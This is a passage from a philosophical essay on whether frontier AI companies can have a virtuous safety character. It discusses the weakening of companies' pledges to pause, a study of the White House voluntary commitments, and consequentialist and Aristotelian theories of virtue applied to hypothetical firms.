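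A harder case is a company that is careful only because its staff disagree. Fricker imagines a jury whose members are all prejudiced, but in different directions, so their prejudices cancel out. She thinks the jury's fairness is an accident, not a virtue. Baddorf and McKay accept this for a one-off jury, but they think a legal system that reliably produced balanced juries could have a real virtue. Similarly, a company might reach sensible launch dates by having an impatient product team argue with a nervous safety team. On their view this could be a virtue as long as the company kept the two sides evenly matched, but it would stop being one if most of the safety team resigned and nobody replaced them.

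The functional account fits large AI companies best because it explains how a company's trait can outlast the people who work there. It is weakest on motive, because a company that tests its models well only to avoid a regulator's fines might have the same routines as Alder until the rules changed. Judging a company's character therefore depends largely on whether its behaviour survives a change of circumstances, and psychologists have found that people's behaviour often does not.

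### Seminarians in a hurry

In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a Princeton seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Being assigned to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan made no clear difference.

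Situationists, including the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, take results like this to show that circumstances explain behaviour better than character traits do. Some defenders of virtue answer that real virtue was always supposed to be rare. Others say that traits predict how someone behaves on average, even if they are a poor guide to what that person will do on a single occasion. Baddorf and McKay note that almost everyone in the dispute thinks people's dispositions are often less broad or stable than we tend to assume. They conclude that companies may not need to be very consistent to have as good a claim to virtues as people do.

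Competition could affect an AI company as lateness affected the students. A company may be even more sensitive to its circumstances than a person is, because it has to keep raising money and can replace an executive who resists. But unlike the students, it can publicly commit in advance to what it will do under pressure, and give someone other than the chief executive the power to enforce that commitment. Public promises to pause are commitments of this kind, so what happened to them is some of the best available evidence about whether AI companies have stable characters.

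### The promises to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the precautions in time. In a footnote, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose one, a rule meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

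In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described its own policy as one "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the promise to pause perhaps its most notable part. As late as March 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

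Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI called it the most significant update yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

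A promise to delay survives for two situations, both involving models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
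- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this commits it to little, since every company has that freedom.

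Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest precautions alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made its old policy easier to keep by writing weaker precautions for the top levels, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

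The changelog of version 3.0 also records smaller changes from earlier years.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after three months of accumulated improvements to a model | Full tests after six months of them | Frequent deadlines crowded out more thorough testing |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all danger thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
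| May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider whom a state has compromised | The main dangers at this level do not come from a few employees stealing a model |

Each reason is plausible, but each change also gave the company more freedom. Anthropic made the last change in the same month that it first activated its level 3 safeguards. In October 2024 the company also published a list, still on Anthropic's policy page (2026), of times it had fallen short of its own policy. In one case it had finished a round of tests three days late. Reporting such a short delay was conscientious. Anthropic also responded by doubling the testing interval, which is less impressive, although it said this would prevent rushed work.

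Other companies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 provided for pausing development or release if safeguards were not ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That month Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

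In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised all four companies for retreating from their pledges "despite calling publicly for a pause". Some of the companies had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk. It also reports that the institute found growing military use of commercial AI, including at companies that once broadly prohibited military work.

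These four companies have different founders, owners and reputations, yet they all loosened the same kind of promise within about two years. This suggests a shared cause, and competition is the obvious candidate. In the seminary study, one hurried student in ten still stopped to help, but none of the four companies kept its pledge intact.

### The promises to the White House

Companies have also made more ordinary promises, which are easier to check than a promise to pause in an emergency that may never come. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for the answers in what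 the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

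The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and the scores they report for individual companies fit the lower figure. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks because they make no models that produce either.

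All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. A situationist would expect something like this, because companies would keep their promises most reliably when doing so is also good for business.

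The scores are weak evidence about character, though, because they measure disclosure at one date. A company that kept its excellent security measures secret would score zero for security, and one date is not enough to tell whether a company's behaviour is stable. Some companies may also have promised what they were already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign, so the study provides no evidence about them.

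### Who can hold Anthropic to its word?

Mikhail Samin objects to Anthropic's part in the AI race, and he has also argued that the company is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. He thinks its leaders have departed from earlier assurances and that its structure does not reliably stop them from doing so.

Version 3.0 of the policy gives this some support. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to appoint some of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The policy does not require the Trust to agree. The same two officials decide whether the company's regular Risk Reports are adequate. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily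 on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

Anthropic can point to several safeguards. Staff can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. About once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. In April 2026, after version 3.0 came out, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

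These checks should make it harder for Anthropic to break its policy, but they do much less to stop it from changing the policy, which is how Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. A board that couldn't revise a mistaken rule would be dangerous too, but a company could require the Trust's consent to weaken a safety promise and still let the board strengthen one alone.

Samin's criticism applies at least as well to other companies. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman but could not keep him from returning. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a board could hardly hold him to a pledge he wanted to drop. If a company's character lies partly in its structure, none of these structures gives much assurance that the company will keep a difficult promise once its leaders no longer want to.

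### Weak character or changed facts?

Dropping a pledge under competition looks like a sign of weak character. The promise to pause was meant to hold even when pausing put Anthropic at a disadvantage. The company already had powerful rivals in 2023, and its footnote shows that it had thought about them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on other companies adopting something similar, and had said at most that they would revise it as they learned more.

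On the other reading, Anthropic responded reasonably to the facts. A pause was meant to prevent a catastrophe. If everyone else carried on, a pause by one company might prevent nothing and might leave the field to people who cared less. Sticking to a plan that no longer protects anyone is stubbornness, which is not part of noticing risks and giving them weight. Anthropic had also said in 2023 that it would revise the policy as needed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author apparently had a say in the original design, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits. It argues that changing good policies for bad reasons should be hard, but that not every change should be.

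Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company would probably find some of the later precautions difficult or impossible, and that it had hoped governments would be helping by the time those precautions were needed. But the old policy already required Anthropic to pause if it could not meet them. If the precautions are impossible for now, the pause might have to be very long, but Anthropic could still pause. Its case therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that a pause by Anthropic alone could leave the world less safe.

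That is a claim about net impact, so a critic who wants to judge Anthropic's character cannot ignore net impact altogether. The critic needs to ask whether Anthropic had good grounds for its belief, and whether it examined the question as hard as it would have if the answer had been inconvenient. The critic does not need to know whether the belief is true, because a careful company can be wrong about what its rivals would do. Even if Anthropic did both, it may owe something to people who relied on the promise, such as employees who took jobs because of it.

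Internal records could help to decide between the two readings by showing when the company began to doubt its promise. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing the threshold would have required level 3 security and a written safety case but would not by itself have forced a pause, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers move ahead, has not yet arisen. The charitable reading would be more plausible if minutes showed staff worrying about that situation long before any launch was at risk, and less plausible if they showed executives asking how to get a particular model past the policy.

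How openly a company changes its pledges is also relevant. *The MisAnthropic Statement* charges that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". This fits badly with version 3.0, which came with a long public explanation. The charge is fairer to the May 2025 change, which Anthropic made by amending a footnote, though it also logged that change publicly.

A company that loosens its commitments when the facts change should also tighten them when the facts call for it. Anthropic has said it will delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. If that happens and the company finds reasons why the condition does not quite apply, its appeal to changed facts will look like an excuse. If it delays and loses customers, outsiders will have about the best evidence of good character they could hope for. OpenAI will face the same test if it has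 relaxed a safeguard because of a rival and the rival then improves its own safeguards.

Competition is also a much better excuse for some failures than for others. Protecting model weights, publishing candid risk reports and supporting laws that would bind both the company and its rivals are worth doing even if everyone else is careless. If a company dropped its promise to pause but spent heavily on these measures, it would seem to have responded to the facts. If it neglected them as well, the collective action problem would explain much less of its behaviour.

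Even a good record on all of this would not show whether the character belonged to the company or to its leaders until those leaders had changed. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, was chief executive both when the company promised to pause and when it dropped that promise, so outsiders have not yet seen how much of its caution would remain under someone else.

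## Do ethical theories let character be judged apart from consequences?

A critic who asks whether Anthropic had good grounds for dropping its promise to pause is judging the company's beliefs about consequences, not the consequences themselves. On some ethical theories, consequences affect the judgement of character only through such beliefs. On others, character depends entirely on consequences, though usually not the ones people have in mind when they argue about whether an AI company should exist.

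### Ten careful companies

Suppose ten frontier AI companies each delay any model that fails its safety tests, even when they lose customers as a result. At nine of them, this carefulness lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point per company, compared with the chance if that company were careless. At the tenth, Juniper, it raises the chance by four points. Legislators see Juniper's spotless record, conclude that AI companies can regulate themselves, and shelve a safety law. If Juniper had been careless, it would have had accidents, and the legislators would have passed the law. If the effects simply add up, the carefulness of all ten companies lowers the risk by 9 − 4 = 5 points, an average of half a point per company.

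These figures compare each company with a careless version of itself, not with a world without it, so a company's figure can be positive when its net impact is negative, or the reverse. Hazel, one of the nine, runs tests that stop dangerous models, but its arrival sped up the race. Juniper's arrival did some good, because a secretive rival would otherwise have taken its customers and hidden its own accidents from the legislators.

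| | Risk as things are | Risk if the company were careless | Risk if it did not exist | Effect of its carefulness | Its net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 20% | 21% | 18% | Lowers risk by 1 point | Raises risk by 2 points |
| Juniper | 20% | 16% | 23% | Raises risk by 4 points | Lowers risk by 3 points |

The claim that a trait is good if its consequences are good is ambiguous. It could refer to the trait's consequences in companies generally or in the company being judged. Neither is the same as the consequences of the company's existence, since Hazel does harm overall despite having a helpful trait, and Juniper does good overall despite having a harmful one.

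### Is the trait useful, or is the praise?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, a consequentialist who measures outcomes by happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), he distinguished the goodness of a disposition from the rightness of an act. An act that will probably do more harm than good can come from a disposition that does more good than harm overall. His main example is the scrupulously conscientious person. People often call conscientiousness fanaticism when it does damage, but Sidgwick thought a utilitarian could set the particular case aside and still count conscientiousness as a good element of character. By that reasoning, Juniper's carefulness is good because carefulness generally lowers the risk.

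Sidgwick also distinguished the usefulness of a quality from the usefulness of praising it. He thought that, for a utilitarian, a quality deserves praise if praising it will do good by producing more of it. The historian W. E. H. Lecky had argued that the selfish instinct to accumulate wealth benefits the world more than generosity does. Sidgwick could accept this and still not praise selfishness, since people will always have plenty of it. Similarly, the ambition to be first may be behind most of the useful things AI companies have made, but it will survive without praise, while a willingness to lose customers over a failed test might not.

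Sidgwick thought it reasonable to praise conduct that does more for happiness than an average person's would in the same circumstances, as long as people keep trying to raise the average. This gives a utilitarian a reason to praise the best company in a weak field, even if the company should be doing much better.

But praise also has consequences. If the legislators shelve the law because of Juniper's high grades, a utilitarian may have to stop praising Juniper in public, however good its disposition is. An organisation that rated companies on this principle would sometimes have a reason to publish a grade that its evidence did not support. Readers who discovered this would stop trusting the grades. That gives a utilitarian a reason to grade honestly, but the reason is only as strong as the risk of discovery and the damage discovery would do.

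### Wrong acts from good motives

A person can commit blameless wrongdoing knowingly, without the ignorance Alice had when she bought the bus ticket. In Parfit's (1984) example of it, Clare can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She chooses her child out of love, although as a consequentialist she believes this is wrong because it makes the outcome worse. But strong love for one's children is part of one of the best sets of motives a person can have, and it would be wrong for her to make herself lose it. Clare concludes that acting immorally in this case does not make her an immoral person.

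An AI company could be in a similar position. It might have a firm rule against launching any model that fails a test, and a model that would help doctors during an epidemic might fail. Its staff believe that launching would be better on this occasion, but they hold the model back because the rule is so much a part of how the company works. Parfit thinks such dispositions are worth keeping because people easily persuade themselves that what they want to do would be for the best. It is therefore better, he argues, if most of us are strongly disposed not to kill, even when we believe that a killing would improve the outcome. He thinks this disposition should give way only when the improvement seems very large. A company that wants to launch a product is at least as likely to deceive itself.

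Parfit argues that it can be wrong to act on a disposition one ought to have. He imagines that an enemy will kill his children unless he lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. He ought to agree, although he knows that he will later help the enemy commit minor crimes to keep the film from wrecking his career. Those crimes are still wrong, even though he was right to make himself disposed to commit them. Similarly, a company could have the best possible safety culture and still do wrong when it acts on it.

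Juniper cannot use Clare's defence as it stands, because the world would have been safer if Juniper had been careless. Parfit considers a version of this problem in which Clare saves her child's life and lets several strangers die, and the outcome would have been better if she had never loved the child. She can still say that she had no reason to expect this, and that deep motives take a long time to change. Juniper could say the same if it had no way to foresee the legislators' reaction, since a company can hardly drop its testing culture in the fortnight before a vote and rebuild it afterwards. But the excuse weakens once Juniper knows what is happening and has had time to act.

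Parfit argued that a consequentialist can condemn an act without condemning the person who did it. The same reasoning seems to apply to companies, if they have motives at all. Parfit himself was not convinced that consequentialism is the best moral theory.

### What the engineers can ignore

Railton (1984) distinguishes two kinds of consequentialism. On the subjective view, people facing a choice should try to work out which act would do the most good, and then do it. On the objective view, an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of the available acts, however the person decided on it. A "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life that passes the objective test, but makes decisions in whatever way works best. In some emergencies, for example, stopping to calculate would make the outcome worse.

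Railton describes a husband, Juan, who does things for his wife Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who needed help most. He rarely thinks about this, but he would try to live differently if he came to believe his life was morally indefensible.

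The engineers who test Hazel's models can likewise follow the safety framework without wondering whether the world needs Hazel. But Hazel is like Juan only if someone with the power to change its course or close it would be willing to do so if its existence turned out to be indefensible. This ties the company's character indirectly to its net impact. Outsiders can also ask a company's board what evidence would persuade it to stop, and whether anyone is looking for that evidence.

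Juniper seems to fail the objective test, since the risk would be 16% if it were careless. But it could also stay careful and tell the legislators that its good record is no reason to drop the law. If that got the law passed without any accidents, the risk might fall to 14%. Juniper's mistake would then be staying silent, and Railton's theory would give it no reason to become careless.

### Usual effects and this company's effects

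Julia Driver, in *Uneasy Virtue*, defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. She doesn't require good intentions. Huckleberry Finn believes he is helping to steal someone's property when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but Driver still counts his sympathy as a virtue. On this view a company that is careful only because it fears fines can have the virtue of carefulness, as long as its carefulness keeps producing good consequences. This solves the problem that motive posed for Collins's account of corporate character, though some people will feel that it leaves out the most important part of character. Driver answers that good intentions still matter in practice, because people who have them usually do good more reliably.

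Driver's definition applies to types of trait, so it doesn't imply that a company's character is only as good as the company's effects. Hartman and Bronson explain in *Consequentialism and Virtue* that the effects of a trait in everyone who has it count towards whether it is a virtue. Driver compares virtues to seat belts, which exist to save lives even though one occasionally kills someone whose car catches fire. Hartman and Bronson also read her as counting the prevention of harm as a good, so a trait can qualify as a virtue by lowering a risk. Carefulness lowers the risk by five points across the ten companies, so we can call Juniper's carefulness a virtue without working out whether the world is better with Juniper in it.

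This verdict depends uncomfortably on the numbers. If Juniper's carefulness raised the risk by ten points instead of four, the total effect would be 9 − 10 = −1. Carefulness would then be a vice in all ten companies, including the nine where it helps. Hazel would have a worse character because of a vote in a legislature it might never have dealt with.

Driver could avoid this by treating Juniper's situation as a separate context, because she thinks a trait can be a virtue in some circumstances and not in others. She suggests, for example, that chastity may once have been a virtue because it prevented disastrous consequences, but that birth control and paternity tests have changed this. The philosopher Ben Bradley describes a diplomat whose honesty does harm in her job, although honesty does good in the general population. He concludes that her honesty is a virtue in one sense and a vice in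 another. Hartman and Bronson prefer to say either that the good honesty does elsewhere outweighs the harm, or that honesty is not a virtue in the context of diplomacy.

However, a context can be so narrow that it contains only one instance of a trait. For example, Juniper may be the only company whose record is about to sway a legislature. Hartman and Bronson point out that in such a case, applying Driver's theory in effect means judging the instance by its own consequences. This could easily happen with AI, because there are so few frontier companies that any detailed description of a trait may fit only one of them. A critic who uses Driver's theory has to choose how broadly to describe the trait and the context, and that choice may determine the verdict.

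If each company were treated as its own context, Juniper's carefulness would be a vice because it raises the risk by four points compared with carelessness, but Juniper's net impact would still be good. Hazel's carefulness would still be a virtue, even though Hazel would still do harm overall. So Driver's theory makes a trait's value depend on its usual effects, or at worst on its effects in one company, but never has to make it depend on the company's net impact.

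Hartman and Bronson would change the theory so that it also counts what a trait would do in similar circumstances that never arose. This would reduce the influence of luck. If Juniper's carefulness did harm only because the vote happened to fall in the wrong month, the change would favour Juniper.

### Judging everything by its effects

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend global consequentialism, which assesses acts, motives, rules and everything else directly by their effects. *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (Ord, 2008) quotes their definition, in which the right act for someone is the one with greater value than any other they might have performed, and the right set of motives is the one "whose possession has greater value" than any other they might have had.

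Pettit and Smith, unlike Driver, would judge Juniper's carefulness by its effects in Juniper's case. If the only alternative were carelessness, carefulness would be the wrong trait for Juniper to have. If Juniper could have been both careful and outspoken, carefulness was part of the right set of traits, and Juniper lacked outspokenness.

Juniper's individual decisions need to be assessed separately from its disposition. Pettit and Smith stress that motives can have effects that don't come from any particular act. In an example of theirs that McElwee (2020) quotes in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, your obvious benevolence towards me can reassure me whether or not you do anything. Juniper's carefulness does its harm in much the same way, by reassuring legislators. Each delay might therefore be right, because the model was dangerous, even though the disposition behind the delays was the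 wrong one for Juniper to have. Clare's case was the reverse, since she acted wrongly from a good motive.

Founding Juniper is another act, and Pettit and Smith would compare it with whatever else the founders could have done. This test is stricter than asking whether Juniper's net impact is positive. Juniper lowers the risk by three points, but if the founders could have lowered it by five points working for the legislature, then on this test founding Juniper was the wrong act.

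Ord adds that the best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best motives for her to aspire to, or for Rochester to instil in her. So carefulness could be the wrong trait for Juniper to have but still the right one for a conduct rating to encourage, because the rating influences all ten companies.

Critics often object that global consequentialism is inconsistent, since the best motives sometimes lead people away from the best acts. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, thinks the theory can answer this objection. She is less sure that it improves on an account that simply stresses how much motives, rules and other things besides acts improve or worsen outcomes.

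McElwee has a more damaging objection. He imagines two detectives who are holding a suspect, Jones. One of them would sleep better if he believed that the killer was behind bars. At most this gives him a reason to try to acquire the belief, and it is no evidence that Jones did it. Admiration seems to work the same way. The benefits of admiring Juniper may be a reason to encourage people to admire it, but whether it deserves their admiration depends on what Juniper is like. If so, neither Pettit and Smith nor Sidgwick has explained what a judgement of character is about, only which characters it would be useful to have and which it would be useful to praise.

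### When character comes first

Immanuel Kant thought that a good will, the will to do one's duty because it is one's duty, is good in itself and would be just as good if bad luck kept it from achieving anything. So if Juniper is careful out of duty, the legislators' reaction does not make its carefulness less admirable. This assumes a company can have a will, which Kantians dispute. If it cannot, the credit belongs to the people who insist on the tests.

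Kant's distinction also allows an act to be permissible but have no moral worth. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, describes an egoist who pays his debts to protect his reputation and saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. These acts have no moral worth in Kant's sense, but Parfit argues that they are not contrary to duty. Similarly, a company that tests its models only to attract customers may do nothing wrong by testing them, but it gets no moral credit for it.

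Kant thought that a good will uses every means in its power and does not merely wish for good. If Juniper's directors learned that legislators were relying on its record and said nothing because a new law would be expensive, they would lack a good will, whatever the legislators did next.

In Michael Slote's agent-based ethics, even whether an act is right depends on whether it comes from good motives. If Juniper delays its models out of concern for people, both the concern and the delays are good, and the shelved law does not count against either. Slote holds that people who really care about others want to know whether they are helping them, so a company could not protect itself by staying ignorant. If it never asked how its reputation was affecting the politics of AI, it would lack some of the concern it claimed to have.

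Driver doubts that motives alone can explain our moral judgments. A soldier risking his life to save his friends may keep his head down because he is afraid of being shot, and another may run away out of the same fear. We judge them differently, so something other than the motive must make the difference. The fear of falling behind could likewise lead one AI company to cut its tests and another to campaign for a law that would slow everyone down. Driver also thinks it is hard to explain what makes a motive good without mentioning what it usually leads to. Slote can reply that kindness seems good before anyone has measured its results, though this is less obvious for a trait like carefulness, which people mostly value because it prevents accidents.

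Thomas Hurka's account of virtue may suit carefulness better. He holds that virtue is an attitude that is good in itself, such as loving something good or hating something evil. Valuing carefulness would then mean valuing the concern for human life behind it. Hartman and Bronson note that a consequentialist can accept this account by counting the attitude as one of the good things in the world. Such a consequentialist would say that Juniper has a good character, give it some credit for its concern for human life, and then subtract the harm. Hurka thinks that loving a good thing is always worth less than the thing itself, so the concern could not make up for a four-point rise in the chance of losing all those lives.

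Hurka also thinks that virtuous people care about things roughly in proportion to their importance. An executive who agonises over a test report that is a day late, but never wonders how the company is affecting the race, fails to do this. That failure is a defect of character even if the company turns out to have slowed the race.

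## Can a company's carefulness be a virtue if its business does harm?

Critics can build on the example of the executive who never wonders about the race to argue that judging a company's safety character requires asking whether the company should exist. One case is Birch, the careful company whose arrival started a race. Saying that a company "should not exist" means here that, all things considered, the people who run it ought to close it or move it into another business.

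1. A company has safety character only if it cares about the harm it might do.
2. A company that cares about the harm it might do asks in earnest whether it should exist, and acts on the answer.
3. If a company should not exist and could have known this, asking in earnest would have told it so.
4. Birch should not exist, could have known this, and is still in business.
5. So Birch lacks safety character, the very trait people praise it for.

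The conclusion follows from the premises. If Birch had asked seriously, it would have learned the answer, and if it had acted on the answer, it would have closed. It is still open, so either it did not ask seriously or it did not act on the answer. Critics can make this argument and still give Birch full marks in a conduct rating, because they do not object to its tests.

### Care and cleverness

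Someone might reject premise 1 by arguing that carefulness is only a skill, which a company can have without caring about anyone. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls this kind of skill cleverness, the ability to work out what leads to a target and to hit it. It is praiseworthy if the target is noble and "ruthless" if the target is bad. Prudence, which many translators call practical wisdom, includes cleverness but also requires a good target, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be prudent without being good.

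Birch seems to have two aims. Its engineers want to stop a model from helping a poisoner, which is excellent. The company also wants to launch a stronger model than its one rival's, and the tests serve that aim too. Aristotle's distinction explains why good test results can show only that Birch has a skill, but a critic can't use it to decide which aim to look at.

Aristotle also distinguishes virtue in the strict sense from the natural virtue that children and wild animals can have. He thinks natural bravery does harm without understanding, just as a strong body that moves without sight may stumble badly. A weaker body would presumably fall less hard. Birch is like the strong body if its excellent testing attracts the money that starts the race.

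Someone who wants to judge an AI company's character apart from its effects could claim only that the company is good at what it does. Geach argues in *Good and Evil* that "good" works differently from "red". If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together we know it is a red car. We couldn't learn in the same way that it is a good car, because what makes a car good depends on what a car is. Geach says that when he calls a man a good burglar, he describes the man without commending him. "Good AI company" could likewise describe a company without commending it.

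But Geach adds that a good chess move need not be a good human act, even though moving a chess piece is a human act. Whether a move is good matters to people who want to win at chess, while everyone has to choose how to act. So Birch can be a good AI company, which is useful for a customer to know, and premise 1 can still be true. Safety character includes giving weight to risks, and a company can be very skilled at finding risks without giving them any weight.

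### The courage of a murderer

The British philosopher Philippa Foot asked whether a sordid murder, committed for gain in the face of real danger, is an act of courage. Many people will say that it took courage but hesitate to call it a courageous act. *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), a blog post, quotes her explanation, which compares courage to poison. Arsenic is a poison even where it does not act as one. Similarly, the murderer's courage is a virtue, but it is not "operating as a virtue" when he uses it to kill.

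Thomas Aquinas held a stricter view than Foot. He accepted a definition of virtue as a quality that nobody can use badly, as Ray recounts in *A Fact About the Virtues*. By that definition, Birch's carefulness is not a virtue at all, which is the argument's conclusion. Foot could say instead that Birch has the virtue of carefulness but that it isn't operating as a virtue.

Foot also thought the murderer deserved a little credit. In passages that Gauthier quotes in *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, she points out that he at least "was not a coward", which would have been a second defect. She adds that one bad action is hardly enough to show that courage is not a virtue in him, since his courage may also help him do good things for his family and friends. Birch likewise lacks Dogwood's carelessness. But participating in the race is Birch's whole business, not one bad action in an otherwise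 decent life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* describes an exception that Foot later allowed. People may be willing to speak of an act of courage when the evil end is distant from the act, as when a soldier in an unjust war saves his companions. Suppose an engineer at Birch works three nights in a row to stop a model from explaining how to grow a deadly virus. That is an act of care even if Birch should not exist. It is harder to say the same of Birch when it shows the engineer's results to investors to raise money for a bigger model, because the carefulness then helps to advance the race. Foot's exception therefore applies more clearly to the engineer than to Birch.

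### Careful about some deaths and not others

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that a company might care about harm when it tests its models without caring about it everywhere. Aristotle would have denied this. He thought that anyone with prudence has all the moral virtues, so nobody can have one of them in the strict sense and lack another. Most philosophers now reject this doctrine, the unity of the virtues, and plenty of generous people do seem to be timid.

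In *What's up with the unity of the virtues?*, MacIver (2021) describes the philosopher Neera Badhwar's weaker version of the unity thesis. Badhwar allows that someone may be kind to friends and colleagues but not to strangers, so virtue in one part of life doesn't guarantee virtue in another. But she thinks it rules out vice and ignorance in most other parts, so someone who is truly kind to friends cannot be vicious towards everyone else.

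This pattern does not easily explain how Birch could show real virtue in its testing and less in its choice of business. Friends and strangers are different people, but Birch's tests and its decision to stay in business affect the same people. If Birch cares whether they die because its model helped a poisoner, it should presumably also care whether they die because of the race. A company that worried only about the first kind of death might care mostly about blame, since the press would blame it for a death traced to a flaw in its model but would probably blame nobody in particular for a death caused by the race.

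Premise 2 is still too demanding, because a careful bakery does not need to investigate whether it should exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Foot thought that someone who never learns basic first aid lacks charity, because first aid is easy to learn and generally useful. This suggests that a company needs to ask whether it should exist if it has had a serious warning and can find out more with reasonable effort. The bakery has had no warning. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published safety frameworks that describe how AI models could contribute to a catastrophe, and any developer without a framework can read theirs.

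A company that asks whether it should exist also has to act on the answer. It might decide that it should close and then carry on, much as someone who loves their family may keep drinking. Such a company lacks safety character, which requires acting on risks even when that means making sacrifices. But it isn't callous, and saying it "does not care" may be too harsh.

### The executioner of Paris

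The best-known defence against premise 2 is that the company's job is only to build AI carefully, while governments or voters decide whether anyone should build it. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum tested this sort of defence on an extreme case, first in *Professional Detachment* (1995) and then in *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000).

Charles-Henri Sanson was an executioner in Paris for more than 40 years and put almost 3,000 people to death, according to MPR News' *What decapitation tells us about human nature* (2014). He served Louis XVI and then executed him. During the Revolution he served one faction after another, often executing people who had recently given him orders. The Paris Review reports that he began the Revolution as reviled as any executioner and ended his life as "The Great Sanson".

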